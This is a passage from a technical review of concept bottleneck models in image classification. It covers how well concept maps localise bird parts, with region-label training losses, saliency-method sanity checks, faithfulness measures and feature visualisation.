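With species-level labels, the body score is barely better than chance, because a random point in the box would be close enough to count for a part near the box's middle about 14% of the time. The masking results agree with this, as blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered their concepts' scores by only 0.135. Giving each concept its own map and keeping every feature local did not make the model use the right part. Changing the labels but not the layout helped much more with the body.

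Per-image labels were still not enough to locate small parts. Only 8% of peaks for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts were in the right place. None of these experiments added location labels, so they can't show how much such labels would help.

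## Adding spatial constraints and region labels to concept maps

The most direct way to make a "red leg" map highlight the leg is to mark the leg in the training images. Marking every concept takes a lot of work, so several groups have looked for sources of spatial information that require less labeling. Some take rough locations from a model that already links images to phrases. Others train the maps to be compact or selective without specifying where they should peak.

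### Taking locations from CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) use CLIP to produce a target for every cell of a concept map. They lay a 7 by 7 grid over each training picture, draw a red circle around one grid position at a time, and record how well the circled picture matches each concept. The circle steers CLIP's score towards that region but leaves the rest of the picture visible. Their model, SALF-CBM, trains a 1 by 1 filter for each concept to reproduce these scores from the features of an ordinary network. The class predictor then receives the average of each map.

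For concept $m$ and cell $p$, let $q_{m,p}$ list the map's values at that cell in all the training pictures, and let $t_{m,p}$ list CLIP's scores for the same cell. After shifting both lists to a mean of zero, training minimises:

$$-\sum_m\sum_p\cos\big(q_{m,p}^{3},\;t_{m,p}^{3}\big)$$

Cubing each entry gives strong matches more weight. Each term compares different pictures at the same cell, not different cells of the same picture. If the values at one cell doubled in every picture, the loss would stay the same, even though some maps might now peak there. Sharing one filter across all cells limits such changes, but the loss doesn't directly train a map to respond more strongly to one part of a picture than another.

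Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. The maps' average IoU with the outlines was 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for FullGrad, another gradient-based saliency method. FullGrad did better on mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, with 88.4% against 85.3%. For this test they used the ImageNet classes as concepts, so the results cover whole objects, such as geese and cheeseburgers, and don't show that a map can locate a part, such as a leg. The coherence tests by Alshami and colleagues don't show this either, because they included SALF-CBM but did not compare its maps with labelled parts.

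Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, cut the picture into patches instead of circling regions. Their model, LCBM, learns one prototype for each concept, a list of numbers representing how the concept typically looks. CLIP scores select a few concepts that match each patch best, and an auxiliary classification task trains the prototypes of those concepts. Comparing a prototype with the features at every cell gives a map of where its concept seems to be. A further loss pushes the concept score to draw its evidence from the same places. It measures the influence of cell $p$ on the score $s_k$ as:

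$$V_k(p)=\sum_d z_d(p)\,\frac1N\sum_{p'}\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z_d(p')}$$

Here $z_d(p)$ is feature $d$ at cell $p$, and $N$ is the number of cells. The loss converts both maps into distributions over the cells and penalises the difference between them, so it compares cells within a picture.

LCBM averages the features before a linear layer, so its concept scores are ordinary concept neurons rather than channels. $V_k$ is the concept map of the equivalent channel, apart from the constant and a factor of $1/N$. LCBM is therefore a working example of a spatial loss applied to a concept neuron.

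On CUB, Jeon and colleagues checked whether the strongest part of each Grad-CAM map contained the annotated body part. It did for 72.4% of concepts with LCBM, compared with 65.3% with an earlier model that also takes its concept labels from CLIP. However, IoU with the part's box rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%, while the share of the box covered by the map rose from 37.6% to 51.2%. Judging from these averages, LCBM highlighted regions roughly 1.7 times as large, and larger regions are more likely to include a given point. The results on photographs of cars are more convincing because IoU also rose, from 18.2% to 30.4%.

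Both methods depend on how well CLIP detects concepts. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP scores for pictures that show a concept and pictures of the same class that don't. On CUB, the scores averaged 15.58 with the concept and 15.61 without it, and the pictures without it scored higher in half of the trials. Pictures of a different class without the concept averaged 12.73. The scores depended much more on the species than on whether the part was visible, which is the same shortcut that species-level labels encourage.

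These were scores for whole pictures, so CLIP may do better on a single region. LCBM's targets are probably less exposed to the species shortcut than SALF-CBM's, because a cropped patch removes most of the bird while a red circle leaves all of it in view. But Jeon and colleagues suggest that very small patches often show too little for CLIP to identify the part. When they reduced the patch size from 56 to 32 pixels, the share of the box covered fell from about 50% to 44%.

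### Compact maps without a target location

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, use neither region labels nor local CLIP scores. They generate concept labels for each class with a language model and a model that matches text to pictures, and they produce each concept map by applying the concept weights at every cell. They then find the map's highest cell $p^*$ and multiply the map by a mask centred there:

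$$m(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-p^*\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The concept score is the average of the masked map. An extra loss penalises the squared difference between the map and its masked copy, which reduces activity far from the peak. After a warm-up without masks, $\sigma$ shrinks gradually, so the mask covers nearly the whole image at first and only a small area at the end.

This mask resembles the location templates of the interpretable CNN, which also centre on a map's own peak, and it has the same weakness. Suppose three neighbouring cells have values of 3, 1 and 4, with the leg in the first cell and a white patch in the third. With $\sigma=1$, the mask changes the values to 0.41, 0.61 and 4, removing most of the evidence from the leg because the patch scored higher.

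Wan and colleagues tested the method on CUB by comparing each map with a copy masked around the annotated body part. The method reduced the average discrepancy from 6.892 to 0.959. A blank map would have no discrepancy, so weaker maps could account for some of this drop. But the total activity in the maps fell by only a third, so weaker maps are unlikely to account for a sevenfold reduction. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can pick the wrong features in fine-grained data or where concepts occur together, and that its assumption of a small region fails for concepts such as background.

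Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, encourage selective maps in a different way. They train with image-level concept labels and use a 1 by 1 filter for each concept. At each cell $p$, they convert the concept values into proportions $\pi_k(p)$ that add up to 1, then penalise the entropy:

$$-\sum_p\sum_k\pi_k(p)\log\pi_k(p)$$

The penalty is zero when a cell belongs entirely to one concept and highest when all concepts share the cell equally. As written, the penalty discourages concepts from sharing a cell, but one concept could still spread over the whole picture. It also fits poorly with attributes such as "red leg" and "long leg", because they belong in the same place.

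SL-CBM uses cross-attention, rather than simple averaging, to combine its maps with a second list of scores that measure how well the whole image matches each concept. This breaks the equality with a concept neuron on averaged features, but it also lets information reach the concept score without going through the map, so a sensible map may not account for the whole score.

The main test used RIVAL-10, a set of object photographs with 18 outlined attributes. SL-CBM's average IoU was 16.2%, slightly below the strongest rival's 17.1%. It led on Compact IoU, a variant that divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone, with 44.6% against 39.3%. SL-CBM's maps had a larger share of their highlighted area inside the concept than the rival's did, but they covered less of the concept.

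### Training the map on labelled regions

Yan and colleagues return to using labels that mark where a concept is in the picture. Their model, EA-CBM, uses the simplest kind of concept channel, a 1 by 1 filter followed by a plain average. For the main tests, they built it on CLIP's image encoder, a transformer that divides a 224-pixel picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. They train the encoder's last block, the concept filters and a linear class predictor. They use the usual concept and class losses, plus three region losses for pictures that have region labels. Once trained, the model takes only the picture as input.

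The first of these, region-filter matching, averages the features inside the labelled region into a vector $r_c$ and compares it with the filter $w_d$ of every concept:

$$L_{\text{match}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(r_c,w_c)/0.12)}{\sum_d\exp(\cos(r_c,w_d)/0.12)}$$

Suppose the features over a leg have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the "leg" filter, 0.4 with "belly" and 0.1 with "head". The loss is 0.39. If the similarity with "belly" rises to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.71, so training pushes the two filters apart. This works less well for attributes, because the loss penalizes similarity with every other concept, even one that is also true of the region. On a brown, solid-coloured wing, it therefore pushes the "brown wing" and "solid wing" filters apart although both concepts are present.

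Matching doesn't stop the leg filter from responding elsewhere as well. Spatial grounding does this by pushing the map $\tilde A$, without its constant, above zero inside the region $R$ and below zero outside it:

$$L_{\text{grnd}}=\frac12\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in R}\log\big(1+e^{-\tilde A(p)/0.2}\big)+\operatorname*{mean}_{p\notin R}\log\big(1+e^{\tilde A(p)/0.2}\big)\right]$$

With separate means, a small part such as a leg that fills 3 of the 256 cells counts as much as the other 253 cells together.

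The third loss, matched perturbation, changes the picture itself. Yan and colleagues replace the labelled region with a mixture of blurred picture, column averages and noise. They do the same to control regions on the same object, which are either other annotated parts of similar size or shifted copies of the target region. If the concept score changes by $\Delta_t$ for the target and $\Delta_c$ for a control, the loss is:

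$$\log\big(1+e^{0.25+\Delta_t-\Delta_c}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{0.25+\Delta_t}\big)+\tfrac12\,h(\Delta_c)$$

Here $h$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the change, in either direction. If a "leg" score falls by 1 when the leg disappears and by 0.1 when a control region disappears, the loss is 0.62. If the two changes are swapped, the loss is 2.06. The loss includes control regions because disturbing any part of a picture can lower a score, even if that part is irrelevant.

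### The concept trustworthiness score

To measure how well concepts are located, Yan and colleagues adapted the concept trustworthiness score, which Huang and colleagues had introduced with ProtoCBM, a model that predicts concepts by matching parts of the feature grid to learned examples called part-prototypes. For each concept present in a test picture, the adapted version computes the Grad-CAM map, finds its highest point and draws a 90 by 90 pixel window around it. The map scores a hit if the window touches the concept's region or, on CUB, where the test labels are points, if it contains the point. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged first within each concept and then over concepts.

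The window covers 16% of a 224-pixel picture, so a peak at a random position would hit a point near the middle about 16% of the time. A peak 40 pixels from a bird's leg, perhaps on its belly, would still count as a hit. Yan and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on stricter measures that require the peak to lie inside the region.

The score also doesn't measure whether a filter detects the property that the concept adds to the part, such as colour. For "red leg", it uses only birds labelled as having red legs and measures whether the map peaks near a leg. A filter that responded to legs of any colour could get a perfect score.

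### Removing the region losses

Yan and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without the region losses, changing nothing else. They used CUB and five other datasets, which cover everyday objects (PACO-LVIS), animals and vehicles (Pascal-Part), building facades (MonuMAI), computer-generated birds (FunnyBirds) and faces (CelebA). The table gives the trustworthiness scores, with a sequential concept bottleneck model for comparison.

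| Dataset | Sequential model | EA-CBM, no region losses | Matching only | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 52.0 | 39.9 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| Pascal-Part | 55.7 | 35.6 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 49.2 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 33.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 17.8 | 96.5 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | 85.9 | 64.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Removing the region losses lowered the scores from 83.6–99.9 to 17.8–64.8. The CUB score of 17.8 is about what random peaks would get, and always pointing at the centre of the image would probably do better. The channel layout was the same with and without the losses, so this drop is the strongest evidence so far that the layout doesn't localize concepts by itself.

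The models without region losses predicted concepts at least as well as the models with them. On CUB, the average precision for concepts was 32.8% without the losses and 32.0% with them, and species accuracy was 86.2% without them and 85.9% with them. These figures alone give no reason to choose the models with region losses, even though those models' maps landed in the right place.

Matching accounted for most of the improvement. Grounding alone raised the score by 21 to 69 points, and perturbations alone raised it by less than 6. Yan and colleagues ran each version only once, but in the main comparison their full model's score had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points over three runs. Chance therefore can't explain the large gaps, though it could explain some of the small ones, such as the 0.7 points that the other two losses add to matching on MonuMAI.

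Most of the spatial information was already in the features. When Yan and colleagues froze the whole encoder and trained only the layers above it, the CUB score was still 95.5. The region losses could then affect location only by changing the concept filters' weights, and an ordinary concept neuron with the same weights would have the same map. Freezing the encoder also lowered species accuracy to 75.5%.

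Few region labels are needed. With masks on 5% of the training pictures, or 200 birds, the CUB score rose from 17.8 to 81.7, and with masks on 25% it reached 95.3. Yan and colleagues made the masks by drawing squares around CUB's part locations, so one click per part would have been enough. In a harder test, they also removed the concept labels from the other 95% of pictures, leaving only the species labels. The score was 85.5 with region losses and 13.4 without them.

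### Comparing EA-CBM with other models

The sequential model outscored the version of EA-CBM without region losses on all six datasets. This comparison is much less clean than the ablation, so it is only weak evidence that concept channels localize worse than concept neurons. The sequential model uses CLIP's single summary of the whole picture, while EA-CBM averages the patch features. Yan and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM at the input of the last transformer block for the sequential model and at its output for EA-CBM.

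That difference could matter because some patch features in transformers don't reliably indicate location. Kazmierczak and colleagues filter out unusually large features, which tend to store information about the whole picture regardless of their position in the grid. Such features may have produced some of the peaks in the untrained maps. If so, the 17.8 on CUB is partly due to the transformer, and a convolutional network might do better without region labels.

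Other models with spatial designs also scored poorly on CUB, with 24.3 for SL-CBM and 27.6 for ProtoCBM. A competing group produced these results and had to adapt ProtoCBM to a transformer, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

How a model uses region information seems to matter as much as whether it has any. VLG-CBM, which scored 22.4 on CUB, uses boxes from an object detector to decide which concepts are present and to crop training pictures, but not to train a map. PGCM, which assigns segmented parts of the picture to prototypes, trained its segmenter on region masks and scored 51.7. EA-CBM applies its losses directly to the filters and maps that produce the concept scores. Since Grad-CAM nearly reproduces the concept map in this layout, the losses also train almost exactly what the evaluation measures.

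Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a convolutional network, CLIP's version of ResNet-50, whose last grid is 7 by 7. They computed Grad-CAM at the same stage for every model, which removes one of the problems with the main comparison. EA-CBM again had the highest score on all six datasets, by 6.9 to 23.0 points. On CUB it scored 76.2, compared with 53.5 for PGCM, 40.7 for ProtoCBM and 38.2 for the sequential model. One cell of this grid is 32 pixels wide, so the peak can be a whole cell away from the part and still fall within the window.

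The convolutional version was less accurate at identifying bird species (54.3%) than a linear classifier on CLIP's features (67.1%) or ProtoCBM (68.9%). Yan and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with this network, so it is unclear whether the region losses lowered its accuracy, or how well its maps would have localized concepts without those losses.

### A map in the right place can still mislead

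Each patch in the last block of a transformer can contain information from the whole picture, so a peak over the leg could still reflect the bird's head, as it could in Inception-v3. Removing the leg is one way to test for this. Jeon and colleagues blanked out the box around each concept on CUB, and LCBM's concept scores fell to 79.3% of their original value on average, compared with 87.2% for the earlier CLIP-based model. They did not blank out other regions for comparison, so some of the drop could come from damaging the picture.

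Yan and colleagues included that comparison. They filled the concept's region with the average colour of the rest of the picture, then did the same to regions of about the same size elsewhere on the object. They counted how often removing the concept's own region lowered its score more than removing the others did. If the region made no difference, this would happen about half the time. The results for CUB were:

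| Region losses used in training | Trustworthiness score | Own region mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6% |
| Perturbations only | 23.5 | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved nearly all the peaks to the right place but hardly changed what the scores depended on. Perturbations made the scores depend on the right region, but most of the maps still peaked elsewhere, presumably because information from the leg had spread to other patches. For these models, where a map peaked and whether the score depended on that location were almost separate properties, and each needed its own training signal.

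The separation was less complete on other datasets. On CelebA, matching alone raised the second measure from 76.1% to 91.2%, so training a map's location can sometimes change what the score depends on. But on all six datasets, every version trained with perturbations did better on this measure than every version trained without them.

The removal test resembles the perturbation training, which makes the high figures somewhat less impressive. Yan and colleagues used a different fill for the test, so the models can't simply have learned to recognise the training blur, but they might still have learned to lower a score whenever the relevant part looks damaged. Removing a leg also shows that the leg matters, but not whether its red colour does. Testing the colour would require changing it while leaving the rest of the bird alone, much as Bader and colleagues did when they gave a blue jay a yellow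 crown.

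## How far saliency maps can settle the question

The main evidence that the Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model uses the right parts of an image is a few saliency maps that highlight birds' lower bodies. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the saliency method, because some methods produce a clear picture of a bird regardless of what the network has learned.

### Randomising the network

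Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the network. In the first, they replace the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or one layer at a time, and recompute the map for the same picture. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

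The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until the network gets more than 95% of the training pictures right, which it can do only by memorising them. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels can't explain how pictures relate to their true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the plain gradient but sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. In Inception-v3, the maps from these two methods barely changed after every layer had been randomised. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

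In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled, which someone looking only at brightness would miss. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately with signs included, but stayed much higher with absolute values.

Using the plain gradient and other methods, Margeloiu and colleagues found that leg-colour scores did not depend on the leg. Their finding is a little more credible because the plain gradient passed the test.

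### What passing or failing means

Later work made both results harder to interpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise passes easily. Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity partly with SSIM, an index that compares two pictures patch by patch. One of its factors is:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

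Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance and the index would both be about zero, which would count as an excellent score even though the method explained nothing.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion. If two cells in a map change from (10, 11) to (11, 10) after randomisation, the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.995, although the cells' order has flipped. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a transformer's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163. The top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what would be expected by chance.

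A saliency method can also fail a sanity check because of the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which the correct region was known. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. They give example maps and no score, but the examples are enough to show that the method can respond to training. Most CUB photographs show a single bird near the middle, so a usable method might fail the check on them.

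Binder and colleagues add that randomising the upper layers shouldn't change the whole saliency map. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, and a faithful map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation. They also compared methods by covering salient regions and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, despite doing worse under randomisation. Binder and colleagues warn against ranking methods by randomisation alone.

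The test is still useful, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity. For concept channels, one could randomise only the concept filters and keep the features below them. If the "red leg" map still covered the lower body, the filter's training would explain little of the map's location. Klein and colleagues don't report such a check for their leg-colour maps.

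### The same model with three scores

The CBM-Bench evaluation of six concept bottleneck models shows how much the choice of method matters. Alshami and colleagues repeated the energy pointing game, which gives the share of positive saliency inside the labelled region, with three saliency methods. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For the standard concept bottleneck model, the scores were:

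| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.280 | 0.652 | 0.219 |
| PartImageNet | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.114 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.050 |

Each row uses the same model, so the difference between 0.280 and 0.652 on CUB comes entirely from the method. The method with the highest score failed both randomisation tests.

Edges could explain the jump. The regions listed for CUB are outlines of whole birds, and a bird in focus has many more sharp edges than a blurred background. If Grad-CAM puts 28% of its saliency on the bird, and the guided map is on average five times as strong there as elsewhere, multiplying the two maps raises the bird's share to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.72), or 66%, without adding any information about the concept. On Pascal-Part, where the regions are parts of objects, edges all over the object would help much less, which is consistent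 with the small gain there.

The best model also depends on the saliency method used. Alshami and colleagues ranked the six models by each method and found rank correlations between methods from −0.37 to 0.94, with both extremes on Pascal-Part. The highest was between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which is unsurprising because Guided Grad-CAM includes Grad-CAM. The lowest was between Grad-CAM, which ranked the minimal concept bottleneck model last, and Input × Gradient, which ranked it first.

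That reversal probably means little. With Input × Gradient, all six models scored between 0.048 and 0.059 on Pascal-Part, while a map that highlights everything equally would score about 0.05. The rankings there mostly order models that are all close to chance, and six models are too few for a stable correlation. The poor localization of small parts is a firmer result, because it appears with all three methods.

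### Enlarging a coarse grid

Grad-CAM and concept maps start as small grids. In a ResNet50 with a 224-pixel input, the last grid is 7 by 7, so neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which spreads a single active cell over a square 64 pixels wide. At a distance of $x$ pixels across and $y$ pixels down from the cell's centre, its value is multiplied by:

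$$\left(1-\frac{|x|}{32}\right)\left(1-\frac{|y|}{32}\right)$$

The enlarged map contains no more information than the original 49 numbers, although it looks smooth and detailed. Suppose a bird's leg is 8 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall, and the only active cell sits exactly over its middle. Adding up the values above shows that only 20% of the saliency falls on the leg, a score of 0.2. No other Grad-CAM map on this grid could score higher for that leg, unless the leg were at the edge of the picture. Comparing 0.2 with 1 would therefore underrate the model.

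However, coarseness probably doesn't explain the low Pascal-Part scores. The average labelled region there covers about 5% of the picture. A square of that size is 50 pixels wide, and a single well-placed cell could have about 90% of its saliency inside the square. Real parts are less compact than squares, but that is unlikely to account for a score of 0.06. Input × Gradient, which works on individual pixels, did no better.

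A more basic problem is that the map shows where a value is stored, which may not be where it came from. For example, a picture might have three patches, a head, a belly and a leg, with input values 2, 0 and 0. If the lower layers have learned to copy the head's value into the third cell, the last grid is (0, 0, 2), and Grad-CAM on that grid highlights the leg. The gradient with respect to the input is nonzero only at the head, the true source.

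### Tracing one concept back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't stop at the last grid. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapt it to follow one concept at a time. The ordinary rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit among its inputs:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

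Here $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total. If three channels contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a class score with a relevance of 12, they receive relevances of 6, 4 and 2.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) then sets the relevance of every unselected channel to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. If the user selects only the first channel, the values in the final map add up to 6, that channel's share of the prediction. The user can also select several channels together, so a concept doesn't need a channel of its own.

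Achtibat and colleagues work out what a channel detects by looking for pictures in which it is most relevant to a class, which may not be the pictures that activate it most. This can reveal differences between similar channels that activation maps alone would not show. In one VGG-16, four filters responded to buttons or keys, often in the same places. For a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour of the correct class and a keyboard filter counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were almost exactly reversed.

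They also ran a user study with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations from one method and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, which they could get right half the time by guessing. Each method had 25 participants, who were recruited online and didn't need to know about AI.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
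|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The people who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than chance, yet they reported the most confidence, about 77%, and rated its maps among the clearest. CRP got the lowest ratings for clarity. This is good evidence that people's impression of a map is a poor guide to what they can learn from it.

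The study shows less clearly why CRP helped. Unlike the other groups, CRP users also saw example pictures for each channel, so the examples may account for much of the benefit. A thick border that participants have been told about is also easier to judge than the source of a leg-colour score.

### Building a concept map from many channels

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine all the channels of a layer into a map for each concept, then combine those maps into one explanation of the class. The network needs no retraining:

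1. A language model suggests attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. Attributes that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object are dropped.
2. For each concept, they average the channels' values over 100 outlined segments that show it and over 100 segments that show other concepts. The difference gives each channel a weight.
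3. They add up the channels with these weights at every cell, set negative results to zero and rescale the map.
4. They multiply this map by a relevance map for the class, so that it keeps only places where the concept is present and also matters to the prediction.
5. They blank out the concept's region and record the relative drop in the class's probability. This drop is the concept's weight in the final map.

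For example, suppose two channels average (3, 1) on beaks and (1, 2) on other segments. Their weights are 2 and −1. A cell with values (2, 1) then scores 3 for "beak", and a cell with values (1, 3) scores −1, which becomes zero.

The map in step 3 is what a 1 by 1 filter with the same weights would produce, apart from the rescaling and the zeroing of negative values. ConEx in effect makes a concept channel out of an ordinary network's features. It still uses spatial information, because the outlines in step 1 serve as automatically generated region labels. When Elisha and colleagues used whole pictures instead of outlined segments, the average similarity between a concept's weights and the features of new segments fell from 0.68 to 0.59. This comparison favours weights that came from segments, because the features it uses also came from segments.

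On CUB, they covered the most salient pixels first and measured how quickly the class's probability fell. ConEx scored 8.19, Grad-CAM 12.63 and the best rival 9.21, where lower is better. When they instead revealed the most salient pixels first, ConEx scored 59.47, Grad-CAM 55.73 and the best rival 58.13, where higher is better. ConEx may have an advantage in these tests because step 5 also covers regions and measures the probability.

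The FunnyBirds benchmark is a more demanding test because it removes whole body parts from computer-generated birds. Its correctness score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the importance a map gives each part and the effect of removing that part. ConEx had the best score, 0.64, and Grad-CAM scored 0.56. These scores correspond to correlations of only 0.28 and 0.12, so even the best map was a weak guide to which parts affected the classifier's output.

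In one study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and picked the matching one from five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% for two earlier concept methods. The study measured how recognisable the concepts are, not whether the network relied on them.

### Checking explanations against the network's output

A map can also look convincing while the concepts in it fail to account for the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this by rebuilding the network's output from the explanation alone. They multiply each concept's score by its stated importance for a class and add up the results:

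$$\hat y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{i,k}\,c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the score of concept $k$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$. They compare the rebuilt class scores with the real ones. They also convert both sets of scores into probabilities and measure the distance between them as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.7, 0 and 0.3, the top class matches but the distance is 0.2.

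They tested the measure on explanations of known quality. The final layer's own weights make a perfect explanation, and its distance was 0. The distance rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score with random importances, because its calculation doesn't include them.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels and concluded that none was faithful. On a ResNet50 that classified objects, a sparse autoencoder did best, with a distance of 0.195. Another method predicted the same top class as the network for 99.7% of pictures, but its distance was 0.384.

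The measure covers only the last layer, so it can't show which part of the image a concept score comes from. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear class predictor, the class scores are a weighted sum of the concept scores. The distance would therefore be zero by design, even if every "red leg" score came from the bird's head.

### Region labels, removal and controls

Testing whether a "red leg" score depends on the leg requires both region labels and removal tests. The labels make it possible to check where the saliency map peaks. The removal tests compare how far the score drops when the leg is removed with how far it drops when a control region of similar size is removed. The next table gives made-up results for four models.

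| Map peaks on | Drop without the leg | Drop without the control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | 0.6 | 0.1 | The score uses the leg |
| Leg | 0.1 | 0.5 | The evidence comes from elsewhere |
| Leg | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any damage lowers the score |
| Belly | 0.6 | 0.1 | The score uses the leg but the map misplaces it |

A saliency map alone can't distinguish the first three possibilities. The second and fourth are realistic, since Yan and colleagues found with EA-CBM that some training losses moved the maps' peaks while others changed what the scores depended on.

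Removal has its own weaknesses. Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that a network may behave unpredictably on the resulting unnatural picture. Alshami and colleagues left removal tests of location out of their benchmark because of such artefacts. A control region reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a grey patch over a leg may differ more from the images the network was trained on than a grey patch over a plain belly.

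Trying several fills is an easy safeguard. Elisha and colleagues compared black, two kinds of noise, blur and patches from other pictures, and found that the differences between methods changed by less than 2%. This result is reassuring for whole-class predictions, but it may not hold for a small part.

Studies should also report results separately for each concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masked the evidence for concepts in medical images and found that the link between the masking and the concept's response varied by concept. One of its two systems did better on lesions in several datasets, and the other was more consistent on blood vessels. On CUB, an average over 112 concepts could likewise hide the fact that a model uses the crown for "crown color" but never uses the legs.

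## Why generated images of concept channels are hard to read

A saliency map shows which parts of one photograph a channel responds to. Activation maximisation generates a new image that makes the channel respond strongly, so it might show what a "red leg" channel detects in general. When Klein and colleagues tried it on their bird channels, they couldn't recognise the resulting images.

### One cell or a whole channel

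The method keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the picture $x$. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects an objective $J$, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, repeated this step 2,560 times for most of their pictures. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the objectives for one cell and for a whole channel:

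$$J_{\text{cell}}=A^k_{ij}(x),\qquad J_{\text{channel}}=\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}(x)$$

Dividing the second by the number of cells turns it into the channel's mean, which doesn't change which picture is best.

The channel objective tends to repeat a pattern across the picture, because the filter has the same weights at every position. A pattern that raises one cell will also raise another cell if the optimiser copies it there. The vertical-strip filter from the first worked example shows the effect. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the left picture below is a best one for the bottom-right cell, and the right picture is the best one for the whole channel after the ReLU:

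$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both pictures give the bottom-right cell its maximum of 6, so adding a second strip doesn't increase the one-cell objective. But the channel's mean is 1.33 for the left picture and 4 for the right one.

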